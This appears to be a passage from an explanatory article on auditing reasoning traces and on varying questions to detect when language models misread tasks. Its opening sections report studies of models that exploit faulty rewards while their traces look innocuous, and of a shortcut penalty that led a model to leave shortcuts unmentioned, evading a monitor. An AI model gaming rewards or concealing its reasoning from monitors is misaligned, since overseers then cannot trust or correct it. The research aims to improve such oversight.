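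Here the traces mostly discussed the task as posed while the responses served a different goal, so someone auditing the traces would have missed the problem. A stronger monitor helped only where the trace had a clue, such as a list of more topics than could fit within the word limit.

These faulty rewards directly contradicted the prompt, whereas the reward for a misreading usually doesn't. To test whether the contradiction explained the monitor's poor performance, Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt. The monitor still did poorly with two of the three models. With the third, it did better because the traces listed many topics, which suggested that a long response would follow.

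Their remedy makes the model write about what earns a high reward. They collect responses and their rewards from throughout training, and use another model to propose descriptions of what the high-reward responses have in common. They keep the description that most improves an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. Then they repeat the training with the description in the prompt for half of the sampled responses, but teach the model to produce those responses without it. Afterward the monitor flagged 85% of the exploiting responses, and the traces contained sentences such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The monitor also raised more false alarms, including some about models trained with the correct reward, especially on the judging task.

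This remedy infers what the reward favors by comparing responses with high and low rewards, so it may not work for many rewarded misreadings. If finding a rectangle's area and finding its perimeter both earn a reward of 1, the comparison shows no difference between the two readings. The remedy could help where misreadings pass the checker more often than correct readings, as with a faulty reference query.

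### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Developers can also make traces less informative by rewarding or penalizing their contents. In 2025 research that Puduppully and colleagues cite, models penalized for bad reasoning in their traces kept exploiting their rewards but wrote traces that looked harmless.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the size of this effect from a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. In a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, but that features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

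Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% increase reflects an equal increase in shortcuts, so that it took 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would rise from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would fall only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by the words in its traces would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. A May 2026 OpenAI study, cited by Yan and Hewitt, also examined what happens when a developer accidentally grades traces during training.

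A model that misreads a question usually has nothing to conceal, so penalizing shortcuts would not necessarily make its misreadings harder to find, but rewarding correct readings might. Yang and colleagues' modeling reward for physics scores the setup that a model writes, which is the text an auditor would want to inspect. A model trained with this reward could learn to write a setup that matches the reference without using it to solve the problem, so the developer can no longer treat the setup as independent evidence of how the model read the task.

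How serious this is may depend on whether the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output. Yan and Hewitt cite work by Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) in which traces became less informative when they conflicted. The two rewards usually agree, because a correct setup normally helps a model reach a correct answer. They conflict on tasks where a misreading passes more easily than the correct reading, and the audit matters most on those tasks.

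### When a trace is good evidence

Supporters of audits can accept all these results and still argue that an incomplete trace can be useful. Puduppully and colleagues do not dispute that monitoring imperfect traces can help, and they cite a 2026 evaluation in which most leading models were fairly easy to monitor.

A trace is better evidence of which problem a model solved when the model could not have solved the task without writing. The model trained on swapped traces could answer short problems whatever it wrote, but it failed on long ones. Consistent with this, a 2025 study also cited by Puduppully and colleagues found that models struggled to evade monitors on tasks that required written reasoning. Even when a model needs the trace, the trace may contain errors. The model trained on valid traces needed to write a trace to solve the 23-operation problems, but many of the traces it wrote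 were invalid.

It also helps if the auditor has the complete trace. Woodward and colleagues could analyze complete traces because they used an open model, but some commercial services show only a summary or hide part of the reasoning. A developer who has found traces reliable on familiar tasks should test them again on harder ones, because validity fell sharply in the arithmetic study.

In the earlier example with four-option questions, 25 of 565 passing responses, or 4.4%, came from a misreading. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the correct readings. The auditor would flag 74 responses, 20 of them real misreadings. Of the remaining 491, 5 would be misreadings, or about 1%.

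These rates are invented, but they show that an imperfect audit can make a passing answer considerably more trustworthy, even though most of its flags are false alarms. If the auditor caught only 18% of the misreadings, as Yan and Hewitt's monitor did with exploited rewards, the share of misreadings among the unflagged responses would fall only from 4.4% to about 4%.

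## Whether rewording or changing the question exposes a misreading

A tester who can't see a model's written reasoning, or doesn't trust it, can still change the question and see what happens to the answer. Three tests work this way, and the earlier cinema question can illustrate all of them. Tickets cost $4, any group of five or more gets one free ticket, and a model correctly answers that six tickets cost $20.

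### Three ways to change one question

In a paraphrase test, the tester rewords the question in several ways, checks that each version still asks the same thing, and gives each to the model in a separate conversation. One version might be "Seats are $4 each, and a party of at least five gets one seat free. How much does a party of six pay?" The answer should still be $20.

A changed-meaning test alters one number or condition so that the answer should change in a known way. For ten tickets, the correct answer becomes $36, while a model that thinks one ticket in every five is free would say $32. But if the tester asked about seven tickets, both rules would give $24. The tester should therefore list the likely misreadings first, then choose a change that separates them from the correct reading. (The perturbation tests for physics problems apply the same idea to a program that the model has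 written.)

A partial-question test deletes information needed to answer the question. Without the ticket price, nobody can work out what six tickets cost, so a model that still gives the correct answer, $20, either guessed correctly or was trained on the question. To measure how often guesses succeed, the tester makes similar deletions in questions too new to be in the model's training data.

| how the model reached $20 | reworded question | ten tickets | price deleted |
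|---|---|---|---|
| read the offer correctly | $20 | $36 | no answer |
| always thinks one ticket in five is free | $20 | $32 | no answer |
| reads the offer differently in different wordings | $20 or another amount | $36 or another amount | no answer |
| remembers the answer | $20 | possibly still $20 | $20 |

Paraphrasing can't expose a model that always treats one ticket in five as free. The correct rule and the misreading both give $20 for six tickets, so the answer stays the same even if clearer wording corrects the misreading. A paraphrase helps only when it leads the model to a reading with a different answer, such as treating the free ticket as a seventh one and charging $24 for six. Paraphrases can therefore catch misreadings that depend on the wording, but catching a model that consistently treats a task as a familiar one requires changing what the question means.

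### How many variants a test needs

Suppose a model that misreads a question has a 25% chance of answering each variant correctly, as it might with four options, and the variants are independent. It would get three variants right 1.6% of the time (0.25³). A model that reads correctly and gets 90% of such questions right would get all three right only 73% of the time (0.9³).

In the earlier example of 1,000 four-option questions, 25 of the 565 passing answers came from a misreading. The table shows what happens if the tester follows up each passing answer with three variants, assuming the model is 90% accurate when it reads the question correctly.

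| rule for passing the test | correct readings that pass | misreadings that pass | share of failures that are misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three variants right | 73% | 1.6% | 14% |
| at least two right | 97% | 16% | 58% |

Under the strict rule, a pass is excellent evidence of a correct reading, but about six in seven failures are false alarms. The looser rule misses more misreadings, but a failure under it is much stronger evidence of a misreading.

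The tester also needs a baseline, because a model may get a particular question right only some of the time. The simplest way to get one is to ask the original and the variant 20 times each. If the model is right 18 times on the original and 8 times on the variant, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, but it could plausibly explain a drop from 18 to 15.

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Asking the same question again doesn't provide it, since a model can repeat the same mistake. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) inserted a misleading passage into tasks from a graduate economics exam. Models without a reasoning mode gave more consistent answers across repeated runs because they kept returning the same wrong one. Paraphrases aren't independent either if the model misreads them all the same way.

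### Results for reworded questions

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. They used settings meant to make each model give the same output for the same input, so that any change came from the wording. Average accuracy usually moved by less than 5 points, but answers to individual questions were less stable. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, GPT-4.1 got 15% of questions right in some wordings and wrong in others, and the smallest model did so on 48%.

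Rewording questions can change many of a model's results without changing its score, because the gains and losses cancel out. One small Qwen model scored 16.9% on a set of questions about common misconceptions, whether the researchers counted its answer to the original wording or its most common result across all wordings. But the two results differed on 23% of the questions. These figures include changes from any cause, such as forgotten facts and arithmetic slips, not only misreadings.

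Agreement between answers can also be misleading. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models lists of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked whether one person was in front of another. A second version replaced some statements with equivalents such as "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffled the order. They recorded whether a model got both versions right, both wrong or only one right. With 1,024 names, GPT-4.1 averaged 73% accuracy but got both versions right only 57% of the time.

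A model that nearly always says "yes" will agree with itself without reading anything. If it says "yes" with probability q, two unrelated answers agree with probability

e = q² + (1 − q)²

and Jiang and Zhai correct the observed agreement, a, for this:

corrected agreement = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose a model answers "yes" 85% of the time and its answers agree on 75% of pairs. The agreement expected by chance, e, is then 0.745, so the corrected agreement is only 0.02. One of the smaller models tested had 75% agreement on lists of eight names, but its corrected agreement averaged zero over all list lengths.

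With more reasoning, GPT-5.4's answers matched on more pairs, rising from 79.2% when it answered immediately to 99.4% at its highest reasoning effort. But in a separate test with 2,048 names and a different style of rewording, its accuracy at that same setting fell from 94% on the original version to 65% on the reworded one.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports a much smaller test of other recent models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three others each gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least 9 of 10 pairs of moral questions. If models become this consistent in general, paraphrase tests will find fewer misreadings, and most of those that remain will go undetected because they persist across rewordings.

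*Syntactic Blind Spots* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tested math questions that small models had answered wrongly. A language model rewrote them in the style of questions the models had answered correctly. Qwen-7B then solved 57 of the roughly 200 GSM8K problems it had missed, which raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 88.9%.

This suggests that wording caused some of the failures, but the design exaggerates the effect. The researchers reworded only the questions that a model had failed, so accuracy could rise but not fall. They also describe no control in which the model saw the original question again, either unchanged or with a trivial change. If half the failures were on questions that the model gets right half the time, simply asking again would recover a quarter of the failures, close to the 28% that Qwen-7B recovered after rewording.

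### Familiar questions with one detail changed

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) ran a test that changed the meaning of 30 well-known riddles. In one of the original riddles, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left over and there is no trick.

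Nine models answered each version ten times, with no extended reasoning. They averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. The researchers also gave the models the first 40% of each original and asked them to continue it word for word. The last column shows how many riddles each model reproduced almost exactly.

| solver | original riddles | altered riddles | originals reproduced from the first 40% |
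|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| people | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick where there was none. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A correct answer to the original is therefore weak evidence that the model read it carefully, since a model that only recognized the riddle would give the same answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many originals as Claude Opus 4.6 but usually noticed the change, so remembering a riddle doesn't have to make a model miss the alteration.

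Other studies also found models repeating familiar answers after the question had changed. For *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues wrote 149 variants of 25 famous logic puzzles. Leading models solved nearly all the originals but often repeated the standard solution when it no longer applied. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) changed the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which the contestant should switch doors, so that the contestant should stay. Several models still recommended switching.

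The riddle results may overstate the problem for models that reason at length. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) altered stories used to test whether a model can track what people believe. A version of Claude with reasoning did significantly better than the version without it.

### Answers to incomplete questions

*Reasoning or Memorization?* used the partial-question test to look for benchmark problems in training data. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B received only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of them. With the first 40%, it answered 41.2% correctly.

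The study has two baselines for lucky guesses. A Llama model answered 2.4% of the same incomplete problems correctly. Qwen answered 2.0% correctly on LiveMathBench, a newer set it was unlikely to have seen. LiveMathBench is much harder for these models, so the Llama result is probably the better estimate of how often a model guesses correctly on MATH-500. By either baseline, luck accounts for only a small part of Qwen's score.

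In one example, a related Qwen model received the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, exactly as it appears in MATH-500, then worked through a solution and gave the correct answer, 7.

The model may therefore have remembered the question and then solved it, rather than remembering only the answer. Its correct answers on MATH-500 provide little evidence about how well it reads, though its score doesn't show that it misreads the problems when it sees them in full. A model that has never seen the cinema question will pass the test because it can't answer without the price, but it may still misread the offer when the price is included.

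### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) criticizes rephrasing because it can introduce ambiguity or depend on a language model to write the new questions. Its own tests alter the text mechanically and include instructions for the model to undo the change.

Faghih and colleagues tried to prevent such errors. They used GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases and check that each asked for the same information as the original, then used a second model to check that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Human annotators then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and judged that the two questions asked exactly the same thing in 92–98% of them, depending on the benchmark.

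The remaining errors could still matter. If 4% of paraphrases changed the meaning, about 18% of five-paraphrase sets would contain at least one faulty question, which is more than the 15% of GSM8K questions on which GPT-4.1 was inconsistent. Faulty paraphrases might also explain why all 13 models scored between 3.3 and 6.4 points lower on average across the GSM8K wordings, although their accuracy on the originals ranged from 63% to 95%. A fixed share of bad questions would lower every model's score by a similar amount.

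Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check left their conclusions unchanged, and errors in the paraphrases are too rare to explain the much higher failure rates in weak models. For strong models on easy problems, though, a tester should read the failed paraphrases before attributing the failures to the model.

Changed-meaning tests can go wrong in a similar way, when a variant has a valid answer that its author didn't foresee. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reworded puzzles when a model found such an answer. Fascendini and colleagues accepted logically valid alternative solutions, and the gap between original and altered riddles remained under both strict and lenient marking.

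### When a variant is simply harder

A model may also fail a variant because the new question is harder. People found the altered riddles easier, which largely rules this out for the riddles. As a different control, Jiang and Zhai shuffled the statements without rewording them, which changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. When they also rewrote the statements with "behind", the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 fell by another 9 to 11 points, so the order of the statements was not the main difficulty.

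When the numbers in a question are changed, difficulty seems to explain more of the errors. In *DEDUCE*, Pandey, Dubey and colleagues (2025) put new numbers into GSM8K problems and gave models some of the correct steps to start from. The models coped well with longer lists of given facts, but their accuracy fell by 15–30% as the number of steps left to work out rose from one to five. This suggests that the models mostly lost track of the calculation rather than misunderstood what they had been told.

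In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 simple logic questions with four variants each, including some that reverse the correct answer. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both scored 98.9% on the original questions. If they were equally accurate on every version and their errors were independent, they would get all five versions right 94.6% of the time. They did so only 86.6% and 60.3% of the time, respectively.

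Putting a question in the passive voice caused little trouble. The smaller model failed mainly on variants with extra negations, such as asking whether it is "NOT true that cats are NOT mammals". A model that loses track of one "not" answers the opposite question, a misreading caused by the hard wording.

The wrong answer itself often helps to distinguish a misreading from an arithmetic slip. If a model gives $32 as the price of ten cinema tickets, it has probably applied the one-in-five rule, whereas $35 looks like an arithmetic slip. To check whether the model can do the arithmetic, the tester can also ask for a calculation of the same size without the misleading condition, such as the cost of nine tickets at $4 each with no offer.

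Generating variants automatically makes such checks less work, but a variant may have the same answer under both readings. *ReverseMath* (2026) hides one of the numbers in a problem and supplies the original answer instead. The cinema question would become "Six tickets cost $20 with the group offer. What is the price of one ticket?" The answer is $4 under either reading of the offer, so a model that misread the offer would pass again.

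### Training models to answer consistently

Developers can also reward consistency during training. Jiang and Zhai trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on ordering questions, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer plus a smaller bonus for agreement across four versions of the question. On questions that used "front" and "behind", words left out of the training data, accuracy on the original version rose from 55.6% to 81.2%, and agreement between versions rose from 57.3% to 73.3%. Training the model to imitate correct answers barely changed either figure. But on lists of 256 names or more, corrected agreement after GRPO was below zero. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the reward for correct answers, which could account for much of the gain.

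Agreement alone is a poor target. When Jiang and Zhai disabled selected components of another Qwen model, its agreement rose from 81% to 93%, but its accuracy on the original questions fell from 64.5% to 59%. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards each answer for resembling the model's answers to other paraphrases, and adds a reward for accuracy where the correct answer is known. A model that always applies the one-in-five rule to six tickets would still earn both rewards in full, because it gives the correct answer, $20, every time.

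Consistency training may be more useful for the models that supply rewards. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that models that score recordings of an agent's behavior gave the same recording different scores when the task description was reworded. Penalizing this variation during training made the scores more stable and more accurate.

As in the rectangle example, training discourages a stable misreading only if it includes questions on which the misreading gives a wrong answer. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026) adapts GRPO to score pairs of answers, one to a question and one to an altered version, so its method could in principle reward a model for changing its answer correctly as well as for keeping it the same when it should. If the developer already knows both correct answers, ordinary rewards on each question may be enough.
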